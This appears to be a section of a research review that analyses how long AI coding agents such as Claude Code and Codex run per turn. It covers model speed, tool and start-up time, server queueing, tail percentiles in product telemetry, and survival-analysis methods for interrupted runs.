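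### How fast the models generated

To measure speed, Zhu and colleagues divide the number of output tokens in each step by its generation time. The median is 40.7 tokens per second overall, 46.8 for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. This "normalised" speed is lower than the decode speed because generation time includes the wait for the first token. In the earlier example of a 40-step run, each step had a three-second wait followed by 500 tokens at 50 per second, for a normalised speed of 38 tokens per second.

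For Codex, the researchers could estimate the time to first token and the decoding time separately. Its logs give the number of reasoning tokens and the time when the reasoning ended. The researchers measured the model's average decode speed after that point, about 61 tokens per second, and assumed that it had reasoned at the same speed. They then subtracted the decoding time from the generation time to estimate the time to first token, which was about 3.1 seconds per step, or roughly a quarter of generation time.

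Generation tends to be slower in longer conversations. In SyFI TraceLab, Codex's median normalised speed is about 43 tokens per second with 12,000 to 23,000 input tokens and about 29 with 185,000. A step that produces 500 tokens would take about 12 seconds at the higher speed and 17 at the lower. An agent may therefore take longer to produce the same amount of output late in a session than at the start. Claude Code's median stays between 50 and 54 tokens per second over most of its range of input lengths and drops to about 43 at around 740,000 input tokens.

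Speeds also vary widely among steps with conversations of similar length. Server load and differences between model versions probably explain some of this, but the logs don't include the providers' internal timings.

These measurements can be used to estimate how much time a faster model would save these developers. Generation takes 41% of turn time in the June logs. If a quarter of that is spent waiting for first tokens, as in Codex, decoding takes about 31% of turn time. By Amdahl's law, decoding 2.5 times as fast would cut turn time by about 18%, and infinitely fast decoding would cut it by 31%. In contrast, Cerebras' benchmark result implied that generation took about 88% of the original run time.

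The saving would vary widely between turns. In a turn with hardly any tool time, decoding might take up three quarters of the time, and the same speed-up would shorten the turn by about 45%. A 40-minute turn spent mostly on one slow command would barely change. A faster model would therefore make the typical turn much shorter but barely shorten many of the longest ones.

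## Profiling agents on fixed benchmark tasks

The turns in the TraceLab logs all had different tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a long turn was due to the task, the model or the harness. Controlled profiling makes this easier because researchers can keep the tasks the same while changing the model, the harness or the hardware. They take the tasks from a benchmark, a published set of problems with automatic grading, and record when each model call and tool call starts and ends. Each run is a single turn, which ends when the agent stops or reaches a time limit. Nobody answers questions or approves commands during the run, so the wall-clock time includes no waiting for a person.

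An agent may still solve the same task differently each time. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one task three times and got three different solutions, which took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid this variation by recording the model's outputs once and replaying them in later experiments while the harness carries out the tool calls again. The model's decisions are the same in every replay, but the researchers can change how long the run takes by making the model's response times two or three times as long.

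### Shares of run time in three studies

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, hosted on their own server. The five benchmarks covered data analysis, general assistance, software engineering and work in a terminal. The model took 71–98% of the run time and tools took the rest. Tools' share was highest on GAIA, where the agent often has to search the web. As in the TraceLab logs, tool time includes the whole run of any subagent.

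Zheng and colleagues measured 144 runs of Claude Code on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The agent used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU in 111 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 through a cloud service in the other 33, which covered a subset of the same tasks. The model took only 40–45% of the time and tools took 13–24%. Starting the agent and its container, the isolated environment in which it works, took the remaining 31–48%.

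*AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) compares ten agent frameworks on the same 11 SWE-rebench tasks, using the same DeepSeek model on a remote server. Waiting for that server took between 47% (Agno) and 78% (Swarm) of the run time, and tools took 22–43%. The framework's own work, such as assembling prompts, took a negligible share in most cases.

| Study | Where the model ran | Model | Tools | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
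| Yuan and colleagues | The researchers' server | 71–98% | 2–29% | Not counted |
| Zheng and colleagues | Local GPU or cloud service | 40–45% | 13–24% | 31–48% |
| Hong | Remote server | 47–78% | 22–43% | Not reported |

### Start-up time

Much of the disagreement comes from when the clock starts. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues timed, the container software first prepared the task's disk image, and then the agent program launched and connected to the model. Preparing the image took most of the start-up time, and larger images took longer. Their timings exclude downloading the images, which were 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes, so a first run on a new machine would take even longer to start.

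The published ranges combine the two models. Only one way of pairing the ends of the ranges adds up to about 100% for each model, and the left half of this table uses that pairing. The right half uses the reported average tool shares with start-up excluded.

| | GLM, whole run | Haiku, whole run | GLM, without start-up | Haiku, without start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 31% | 48% | – | – |
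| Model | 45% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| Tools | 24% | 13% | 35% | 20% |

Excluding start-up changes the ranking of what causes delay. Over the whole run, start-up is the largest cause for Haiku, and start-up and tools together take longer than the model for both Haiku and GLM. Without start-up, the model takes about two thirds of the time for GLM and four fifths for Haiku, which is much closer to the other two studies. An engineer might try to shrink the disk images after seeing only the whole-run figures, but would look for a faster model after seeing only the figures without start-up.

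Start-up takes roughly the same time however long the agent then works, so its share is smaller in longer runs. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger jobs, including streams of up to 30 tasks. Over 1,750 runs, the median time to set up the environment was 201 seconds and the median time the agent worked was 2,403 seconds, so set-up was around 8% of the two combined. The runs in *AgentCgroup* lasted 5.8 minutes on average with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM. If those averages include start-up, start-up took about three minutes there too.

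Set-up time also depends on the harness and the type of container. In *AOS-Bench*, the median time to set up the agent itself was 71 seconds for Codex and 10 seconds for Claude Code, because only the Codex set-up installed an extra package, Node.js, in every container. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that environments with stronger isolation take longer to start than lightweight containers.

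Whether to count start-up time depends on what the measurement is for. A customer of a cloud service that creates a new container for each request has to wait through start-up, but a developer whose project and agent are already open doesn't. The agent makes no decisions during start-up.

### Tasks, model speed and tests

Even without start-up, how an agent's time is divided varies a lot with the kind of task. Choi and colleagues found that when agents answered questions from a stored collection of documents, tools took 62% of the time. In web search, waiting for outside websites and services took 49% and local tools only 10.5%. In coding, tools took 39% and the model took most of the rest.

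*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) profiled ten applications and found that in five, parts other than the language model took the largest or joint largest share of the time. An agent that operated a desktop spent over 70% of its time on the desktop environment, and one that did machine-learning research spent 90% running experiments. Claude Code spent up to 90% of its time on the model for some requests, such as questions about films, and up to 84% on tools for others, such as those involving maps.

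The speed of the model matters as well. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, tools took at most 17.7% of the time on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. This is less than half the 39% that Choi and colleagues found for coding with Gemini 3 Flash. If the slower models had responded three times as fast and nothing else had changed, the tool share would have been

$$\frac{17.7}{17.7+82.3/3}\approx 39\%$$

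A threefold difference in model speed could therefore explain the whole gap, although the two studies also used different tasks and harnesses.

Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that tools took at most 17.6% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 48% on the same benchmark for a different harness, Hermes Agent. The harness may account for some of this difference, but Hong's comparison is better evidence that harnesses matter, because all ten frameworks used the same model and tasks.

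Excluding start-up, the tool share of time on single tasks in *AgentCgroup* ranged from 0% to 86%. Running tests took 73% of Haiku's shell command time and 45% of GLM's. Other commands also vary widely in duration. In Hong's runs, the median text search with grep took 2.9 milliseconds, while the median call to pip, which installs software packages, took 4.2 seconds. Better hardware shortens such waits. When Chang and colleagues gave Codex more processor cores on tasks with heavy computation, the model replaced the tools as the main cause of delay on some of them.

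For reasons like these, *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), an app development benchmark, compares wall-clock times only within a single computing environment. It also warns that an agent that fails early can look fast because it did less work.

Run time varies even when the task and framework are fixed. Hong estimated that the framework explained 25% of the variance in run time and the task 20%, leaving 55% explained by neither. Hong attributes most of the remainder to the remote server, whose response time varied from call to call. The remainder could also include differences in the solution the model chose on each run, and some frameworks being unusually slow on particular tasks.

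### Failing calls and retries

Agents also lose time when a tool call fails and they have to try again. The measured loss depends heavily on what counts as a retry.

Hong counts the time spent in tool calls that return an error code, plus some of the time before a failed request to the model. By this measure, retries took a visible share of the run in only two of the ten frameworks, Agno and CAMEL. SWE-agent and MetaGPT had far more errors, with medians of 181.5 and 118 per run, but most of their failing calls may have been very short. A failed text search ends almost at once, while a failed package installation takes about three seconds, nearly as long as a successful one. The measure leaves out the time the model takes to read the error and decide what to do next, so it probably understates the delay.

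Zheng and colleagues instead look for three or more shell commands in a row that run the same test. These groups took 7.4% of execution time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM, and 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs had at least one. The longest group had 56 retries. This definition may overstate the waste, because an agent that reruns the tests after each bug fix is making progress.

Some retries are clearly useless. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma made 2,757 attempts to edit files on ADE-Bench, a data-analysis benchmark, and 95.4% of them failed. Yuan and colleagues describe the agent as trapped in a loop of failed edits. The agent averaged 109 steps per task, compared with 18 when reasoning was on, and its longest run took 786 steps. In a log of durations, that run would appear as a very long stretch of unsupervised work.

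### Queueing on a busy server

A model server handles many users' requests at once. When it fills up, new requests wait in a queue, and requests already running may slow down. *JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that generation causes most of the model's delay when few agents share a server, but queueing causes most of it when many do. An agent sends a new request at every step, so it may queue dozens of times in one turn.

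Waiting times grow slowly at first and then very quickly. In the simplest textbook model, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average response time R is

$$R=\frac{S}{1-\rho}$$

where S is the time to handle one request and ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. A request takes twice as long as on an idle server when the server is busy half the time, ten times as long at 90% and twenty times as long at 95%.

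Chang and colleagues measured a similar effect on a service that converts text into numbers for search. A short request took 5.6 milliseconds with no other traffic and 40 milliseconds with background traffic of 106,000 tokens per second. Increasing that traffic by 21%, to 128,000 tokens per second, raised the time fivefold, to 200 milliseconds.

They also measured how requests slow each other down after leaving the queue. A language model generated a token every 8.0 milliseconds for a request running alone on the server, and every 14.4 milliseconds when the server was also handling two requests with very long conversations.

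*AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested servers with a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. The average response time is then the number in progress divided by the number completed per second. For one model running a coding-agent workload on two consumer GPUs, the completion rate fell from 9.2 to 2.2 requests per second when the number in progress rose from 200 to 320. The average response time therefore rose from 200/9.2 ≈ 22 seconds to 320/2.2 ≈ 145 seconds.

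That was an extreme case. In 41 of the 66 agent set-ups compared, the completion rate changed by no more than 10%. But even if the rate doesn't change, 60% more requests in progress means each one takes 60% longer.

Agents overload a server sooner than chat users do, partly because their long conversations fill the GPU memory used as a cache. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents working on Terminal-Bench tasks from 15 to 25, the conversations no longer fit in that memory. The share of input that the server could reuse fell from 99% to 19%, and generation slowed from 30 to 10 tokens per second per request.

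The example used earlier was a 40-step turn with 500 tokens per step and 20 minutes of tests. At the speeds measured with 15 agents, this turn would last about 32 minutes, and the model would account for 36% of that time. With 25 agents, it would last about 55 minutes, and the model would account for 63%. The same turn would therefore take longer at the busy hour, and the model would replace the tests as the main cause of delay. These speeds come from a server with two GPUs, and a commercial provider might add capacity or refuse requests before slowing down so much.

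Tools can also slow each other down. When Chang and colleagues ran eight copies of a Codex task at once, each took 54 seconds on its own set of processor cores but 66 seconds when all eight shared the same pool. Speeding up the model doesn't always shorten the run. Choi and colleagues point out that a faster model can make this slowdown worse, because the agents then run more of their tools at the same time.

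### Short tasks and long turns

Most of these profiles come from short tasks. Choi and colleagues' coding tasks took 21.5 to 95.4 seconds on average, depending on the benchmark. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Marathon* that agent benchmarks consist largely of small jobs, such as exercises of 5 to 10 minutes. Their benchmark has 20 large projects, such as building a clone of the chat program Slack, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours.

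Runs on these projects spend far longer waiting for tools. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 212 published runs from the benchmark and found that the average run spent 9,315 seconds (about 2.6 hours) inside tools, about 14 times the average length of a whole GLM run in *AgentCgroup*. The average run contained 31 tool calls of at least 30 seconds, but runs that built clones of existing products had almost none, while those that restructured code or trained models had 22 to 75.

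The shares of time measured on benchmarks don't carry over to long turns in ordinary use. In the TraceLab logs, tools took about 60% of turn time, more than in any of the coding profiles in the table above. Chang and colleagues also examined 35,037 sessions from a day of real use of a coding agent and found that the model and tools were active for only 20% of the median session.

Benchmarks also cut long runs short. In one *AOS-Bench* experiment, the agent had four hours to work through 20 tasks one at a time. All 15 runs ended within five seconds of the limit, so their durations reflect only the time the researchers allowed.

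## Medians and tails in product telemetry

Benchmarks fix the task in advance, so they can't show which tasks people give an agent or when people intervene. Companies that sell agents can see both in their telemetry, but they usually publish only a few percentiles. The most prominent example, Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, found that the length of a typical turn hardly changed over several months, while very long turns nearly doubled in length.

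### Turn durations in Claude Code

Anthropic timed turns in all interactive Claude Code sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over a few months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the seven-day average of the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic's post also gives the 99.9th percentile as about 42 minutes, which is presumably the level after the fall.

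Turns of this length are rare. If turn lengths were distributed the same way for every developer, someone who sends 50 requests a day would see one about every 20 working days.

Anthropic's clock stops when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts, but Anthropic doesn't mention permission prompts. If waits for permission count towards the turn, as they do in Claude Code's exported traces, users who trust the agent more could have shorter turns. In the earlier example, a 30-minute turn included a 15-minute wait for permission. If the developer had approved everything in advance, the turn would have lasted 15 minutes, but the longest stretch without human input would have grown from ten minutes to 15.

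### Figures from other sources

Three other sources give a rough check on these durations. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions that open-source developers chose to record publicly with a tool called Entire. Zed's *Agent Metrics* gives weekly turn times for agents run inside its code editor by users who agreed to share data. The third is the study by Jellyfish Research, a vendor that combines Claude Code telemetry with its customers' GitHub records. The table also includes the June TraceLab logs.

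| Source | Turns covered | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, early January 2026 | about 45 s | – | – | over 45 min |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, data to September 2026 | about 20 s | under 1.5 min | – | 55 min |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code, spring 2026 | 1 min | – | 27 min | 94 min |
| Zed | Sonnet 4.6 in Zed's own agent, late March 2026 | 55 s | 7.1 min | – | – |
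| TraceLab, June logs | Claude Code and Codex | 38 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | – |

All five medians are a minute or less, so Anthropic's figure for the typical turn looks credible. The figures for long turns differ much more. In the TraceLab logs, one turn in a hundred lasts about 44 minutes or more, while among all Claude Code users in January, roughly one in a thousand lasted that long. The TraceLab figure includes Codex and some long waits for users' answers, but much of the difference probably comes from the users, since a research lab that runs long experiments has more long turns than the general public.

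The 99.9th percentile in *SWE-chat*, 55 minutes, is less reliable than the median. If Claude Code's share of the prompts matches its share of the sessions, only about 160 turns lie above that percentile, and a few busy teams could supply most of them. Entire's own repository accounts for about 16% of all sessions. Baumann and colleagues also count a clarifying question as part of the turn, whereas Anthropic stops timing at the question. Claude Code asks such a question in about 3% of the turns in *SWE-chat*. If one in 30 of those questions went unanswered for 55 minutes, and the wait counted towards the turn, those waits alone would put the 99.9th percentile at 55 minutes.

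Figures for other products may use a different unit. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) add up each Codex user's turn time over a day, excluding long gaps spent waiting for input. By this measure, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile reach about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. That total could come from a few very long turns or hundreds of short ones.

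### Jellyfish's longest turns

Jellyfish's 94 minutes is twice Anthropic's figure, but the two clocks work differently. Jellyfish Research starts a turn at the first minute of agent activity after the user was active and ends it just before the user is next active. It calculates the length as

$$\text{wall minutes}=\frac{\text{turn end}-\text{turn start}}{60}+1$$

with the timestamps in seconds. Because of the added minute, no turn can be shorter than one minute. The median of one minute is therefore the lowest value the formula can produce, and it is compatible with both Anthropic's 45 seconds and the 20 seconds in *SWE-chat*. One chart labels the durations as sessions, not turns. They are probably turns, because another chart of the 99.9th percentile for turns shows similar values.

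The added minute hardly matters for a 94-minute turn, but idle time does, because the formula includes gaps in which the agent did nothing. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test pipeline, and another that a timer woke every ten minutes to check something, without producing any output. Jellyfish calls the second more like a bot than an agent. It left such runs out when it studied what long-running agents build, but it doesn't mention removing them from the percentiles.

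Jellyfish also concludes that long-running agents are more productive, but in its data the longest turns produced fewer commits (saved sets of code changes) per minute than turns below the 90th percentile of length. Turns above the 99.9th percentile averaged 0.404 commits, about 20 times the average of 0.020 for turns below the 90th. But they each lasted at least 94 minutes, so they produced at most 0.0043 commits per minute. At least half of all turns lasted one minute, and 95% lasted no more than eight, so turns below the 90th percentile averaged at most about 4.1 minutes and produced at least 0.0049 commits per minute. However, a commit from a long turn may contain more work.

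The findings on supervision have a similar problem. Jellyfish defines supervision as the share of a turn in which a human is involved, and calls it low at 30% or less. Supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns but 9% of those below the 90th percentile. Thirty seconds of typing takes up half of a one-minute turn and about 0.5% of a 94-minute one, so supervision would look lower in long turns even if developers typed just as much.

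Jellyfish's data are good evidence that most turns are short and a few are very long. The 94-minute figure is best read as the time between human inputs, not the time an agent can usefully work alone.

### Smooth growth and what could cause it

In Anthropic's figures, the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic would expect a jump at each release if autonomy depended only on what models can do. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool, people gave it more ambitious tasks and the product improved. It infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang".

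Some independent evidence supports the part about trust. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and the higher success rate could come from better models as easily as from better delegation.

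The smoothness of the curve is weaker evidence, because users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out. If a tenth of turns moved to it each week, the release would take ten weeks to have its full effect, and the product-wide curve could look smooth even if capability were the only cause. A combined curve can also hide changes that appear in Jellyfish's breakdown by model. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7 it went above 150 minutes while the first users were trying the model, then settled near 90. Jellyfish takes this as a sign that new models extend how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within the older model's range. The spike may have come from a small group of early adopters with unusually long tasks.

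Turns can also get longer with no new model at all. In Zed's own agent, the 90th percentile for Sonnet 4.6 rose every week in March 2026:

| Week of | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 47.4 s | 294 s |
| 15 March | 50.0 s | 335 s |
| 22 March | 52.1 s | 391 s |
| 29 March | 54.5 s | 425 s |

That is a smooth rise of about 45% in three weeks. Zed can't tell whether busier servers, a change in how the model handles long conversations or something else caused it. Someone who had only the curve might well read it as growing autonomy, even if the cause were busier servers, which have nothing to do with trust or ambition.

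Slower tools could have the same effect, particularly on the longest turns, because a few slow calls account for most of the tool time that Zhu and colleagues logged. Jellyfish attributes long runs on user interfaces and data pipelines mainly to idle waits, such as waits for test suites that run the whole application. The 40-step turn in the earlier example lasted 29 minutes, of which 20 were tests. If its test suite grew to take ten minutes instead of five, the same 40 steps would take 49 minutes. That increase is about as large as the one Anthropic reports. Test suites also tend to grow gradually, so they would produce a smooth curve too.

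A product's default settings can also affect how long an agent runs without human input. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans start in a mode where an automated check reviews each action so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic says this lets Claude work for longer stretches. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the prompts switched off. In the other sessions, the stretches without human input could lengthen on the day the default changed, even if users trusted the agent no more than before.

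Harder tasks and a changing user base also affect turn duration, along with the faster models and subagents mentioned earlier, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study measures only the net result. The stable median could therefore reflect changes that offset each other. If tasks required 25% more work and the agent did each unit of work in 20% less time, turn duration would stay the same, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

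A short median turn also doesn't mean that users are withholding autonomy. In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's study, one commenter said they sometimes give agents tasks of 30 to 45 minutes, but that most of their requests are quick questions or tiny bug fixes. An agent that answers a quick question in ten seconds has used all the autonomy the task allows. Showing an overhang would require evidence that users split up or avoid long tasks that the model could have completed unaided.

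### A changing mix of users

A percentile over all turns can also move when no individual user changes. Suppose that 0.3% of experienced users' turns last more than 45 minutes, compared with 0.02% of newcomers' turns. If experienced users account for a share w of all turns, the overall share of turns above 45 minutes is

$$S=0.3\%\times w+0.02\%\times(1-w)$$

Now suppose that many newcomers join, and the experienced users' share of turns falls from 30% to 15%.

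| Experienced users' share of turns | Long turns by experienced users | Long turns by newcomers | All turns above 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.090% | 0.014% | 0.104% |
| 15% | 0.045% | 0.017% | 0.062% |

The 99.9th percentile therefore starts slightly above 45 minutes and ends below, though nobody behaves differently.

How far the 99.9th percentile falls depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. In Jellyfish's data, 1% of turns exceed 27 minutes and 0.1% exceed 94 minutes, so turns become ten times rarer as the duration grows about 3.5 times. If long turns in both groups become rarer at that rate, the 99.9th percentile falls from about 46 minutes to about 35. The median would barely change, as long as typical turns in both groups are about equally short.

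Anthropic offers this as one explanation for the decline after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If the new users had all been inexperienced and had sent as many requests as everyone else, the experienced share would have halved, as in the example. Newcomers probably send fewer requests, but a smaller shift would be enough to produce the decline. With the same invented rates, the 99.9th percentile falls to 42 minutes when the experienced share drops from 30% to about 24%.

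Dilution can't be the full explanation, however, because the user base was also growing quickly in the autumn, when the 99.9th percentile was rising. Either something more than offset the effect of the newcomers then, or the mix of users changed in some other way, for instance because casual users lost interest and left.

Anthropic's other explanation is that people returned from the holidays and swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. That is also plausible, but if hobby projects raised the figure in early January, the near-doubling in the headline ends at a seasonal peak. The increase from 25 minutes to 42 is about 70%.

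Readers of Anthropic's chart have described the decline differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions a slight decline starting in mid-January. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* links the dip to growth in users, as Anthropic does, but also reports a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic's text doesn't mention a rebound. A real rebound would look like the effect of a model release, which Anthropic argues is missing because the trend is smooth. But the data end soon after that release, and a short rise in a seven-day average could have many causes.

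Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support for the idea that a changing mix matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports how many actions each prompt sets off, rather than durations. Prompts set off an average of about 12 actions in expert sessions and five in novice ones, and the gap appeared within every kind of work. Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand, so a veteran user can count as a novice on an unfamiliar problem. Groups of users therefore differ in how much work they get from one prompt, but the study can't confirm the rates in the example.

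The mix of tasks also changed over the same months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, grew from 14% to 21%. Operating software can involve long waits for other programs, so the 99.9th percentile could have risen because people did more of this work, even if they gave the agent no more latitude than before.

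### For and against watching the tail

Despite these problems, Anthropic has a good reason to look at very long turns. New and ambitious uses start with a few people, too few to noticeably change the median. The driverless-vehicle company Nuro, for example, has agents that work overnight to improve scores on its evaluations and return finished code for review in the morning. If one turn in 500 became an eight-hour run, the median would stay at 45 seconds and the 99th percentile would barely move, but the 99.9th would jump to eight hours. That jump would be more informative than the median about what agents may soon do routinely, or where a mistake could go unnoticed for longest.

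The main objection to using the 99.9th percentile is that one turn in a thousand is a poor guide to ordinary use. In the Hacker News discussion, commenters called the choice cherry-picking. One suspected that it measures how extreme users use the product, and found the lack of a clear trend at lower percentiles suspicious. Another complained that the figures don't control for model speed. Someone pointed out in reply that Anthropic's recent models generate text at similar speeds, which helps with comparisons over time within Claude Code but not between companies.

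The objection looks stronger when one counts turns. If we again assume that longer turns become rarer at the rate seen in Jellyfish's data, about one turn in 3,000 exceeded 45 minutes when the 99.9th percentile was 25 minutes. After the percentile rose to 45 minutes, about one in 1,000 did. A change in about seven turns out of every 10,000 could therefore account for the whole near-doubling.

Those seven turns may also not come from seven different people, because the percentile ranks turns, not users. If 1,000 users send 100 requests each, 100 of those turns lie above the 99.9th percentile, and ten users with ten long turns each could account for all of them. A company could then report that its agent works for 45 minutes at a time, even though 99% of its users had never had a turn that long.

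The 99.9th percentile of turn duration is an early sign of what a few users are attempting, but a poor measure of how autonomous an agent is in general use. It also needs more explanation than the median because many things other than autonomy can produce a very long turn.

### What a useful report would publish

Zed's weekly figures are a good model in some respects. They are public, they give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and they are broken down by agent and, for Zed's own agent, by model. But they stop at the 90th percentile, so they would not show the growth that Anthropic found.

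A company could add the 99th and 99.9th percentiles and state how many turns and how many different users lie above each. It could also publish the share of all run time that long turns account for. In the June TraceLab logs, where the mean turn is 4.3 minutes, the longest 1% of turns make up at least a tenth of the time. Many of the competing explanations above could then be tested with a few breakdowns:

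| Breakdown | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| How long the user has had the product | Newcomers dilute the long turns |
| Model and speed setting | A new release or a slower server changes the duration |
| Permission mode | A new default removes approval waits |
| Time spent on generation, on tools and waiting for the user | Test suites have slowed down, or questions go unanswered |
| Type of task | People ask for more work that involves waiting |
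| How the turn ended | Users interrupt long turns more or less often |

The breakdown by experience would help most in explaining the January decline, and one of the Hacker News commenters asked for it. It would also let the company recalculate the overall figure with a fixed mix of users. In the example above, the company would weight experienced users' turns at 30% and newcomers' at 70% in every month, and the share of turns above 45 minutes would stay at 0.104%. If the share in the real data still fell after this adjustment, newcomers alone couldn't explain the decline.

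Some of this would be easy, because Jellyfish already defines "active minutes", the minutes in a turn during which the agent showed any activity, alongside wall minutes. Publishing the 99.9th percentile of both would show how much of the 94 minutes was idle time, although an agent waiting for a test to finish might still count as active.

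## Which runs are counted

Every percentile and breakdown a company publishes depends on which runs it includes. A run may end because the agent finishes its task or stops to ask a question, the user interrupts it, or the software crashes, and some runs are still going when the analyst collects the data. Counting only the finished runs usually makes the typical run look too short, while counting only the runs in progress at one moment usually makes it look too long.

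### How a run can end

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, stresses that a study of durations should state which event marks the end of the duration. For agents, this could be at least two events, the agent handing back control by itself or the task being done. The same ending can give an exact duration under one definition and only a lower bound under the other.

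| How the run ended | Time until the agent hands back control | Time until the task is done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished | Exact | Exact |
| The agent asked a question | Exact | Lower bound |
| The user interrupted | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| The software crashed | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| Still running when the data were taken | Lower bound | Lower bound |

Many turns end because the agent asks the user for something. Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped itself in a sample of turns. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, the most common reason, and to request missing passwords or access in another 12%. An agent that stops after four minutes for a password might have worked for another hour if the user had supplied it at the start. Claude Code also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks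 as on the simplest, so the tasks that need the most work are also the most likely to be split into several short turns.

Some benchmarks state what ends a session. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), where a simulated user talks to a coding agent, a session ends when every subtask is resolved, when the simulated user loses all confidence and gives up, or when the conversation reaches a turn limit. *SWE-Journey* also notes that its turn counts are the lengths sessions reached, not budgets fixed in advance. Without that information, a reader couldn't tell a short, successful session from one the user abandoned.

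### Ten runs, three medians

Suppose an analyst has ten runs. Five finish, after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60 minutes. Users cut off the other five after 10, 20, 30, 45 and 90 minutes.

The finished runs have a median length of 15 minutes. This underestimates how long runs last when nobody interferes, because users have more time to interrupt a long run, so short runs are more likely to finish. The five unfinished runs had already lasted 39 minutes on average when they were cut off, compared with an average of 22 minutes for the finished runs.

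The analyst could instead treat all ten runs as if they had ended naturally, which gives a median of 20 minutes. Anthropic measures turn durations this way. The resulting median fairly describes how long agents ran in practice, but it still underestimates how long they would have run if left to finish.

The third option is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for durations that are partly unknown. It uses each unfinished run for as long as someone observed it and then drops it from the calculation. At each time when a run finishes, the analyst counts the runs still going just before, n, and the runs that finish, d. The estimated share of runs that last beyond that time is

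$$S(t_j)=S(t_{j-1})\times\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

where S starts at 100%.

| Minute | Still going just before | Finish | Fraction that continue | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 57% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 29% |

At minute 10, one run finishes and a user interrupts another. By convention, the interrupted run still counts as running at that minute and drops out immediately afterwards, which leaves seven runs. The interruptions at 30 and 45 minutes don't change the estimated share, but they reduce the number of runs in the next calculation. The share first falls to 50% or below at minute 60, so the estimated median is 60 minutes, four times the median of the finished runs.

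That estimate is very uncertain. Only two runs were still going at minute 60, and if the one that finished then had finished at minute 46 instead, the median would be 46. Even at minute 20, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share still running is about 25% to 89%. Clark and colleagues warn that such intervals are often wide at the far end of the curve and suggest ending the plot earlier. Estimating the 99.9th percentile therefore requires a great many long runs observed to the end.

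An average over a fixed period is steadier. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the Kaplan–Meier method to agents that can end an episode by making a claim, and treats episodes without a claim within 20 steps as censored. It reports the area under the curve up to that limit, which is the average number of steps before a claim. The same calculation for the ten runs above, with a limit of one hour, gives about 40 minutes.

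### How much interruptions matter in practice

Half of the runs in the example are unfinished, but interruptions are much rarer in real use. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupt Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they leave to the agent. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%.

If users interrupt 5% of turns, the interruptions can hardly affect the median duration. Even if every interrupted turn would otherwise have lasted longer than the true median, that median would be no higher than the 55th percentile of the recorded durations.

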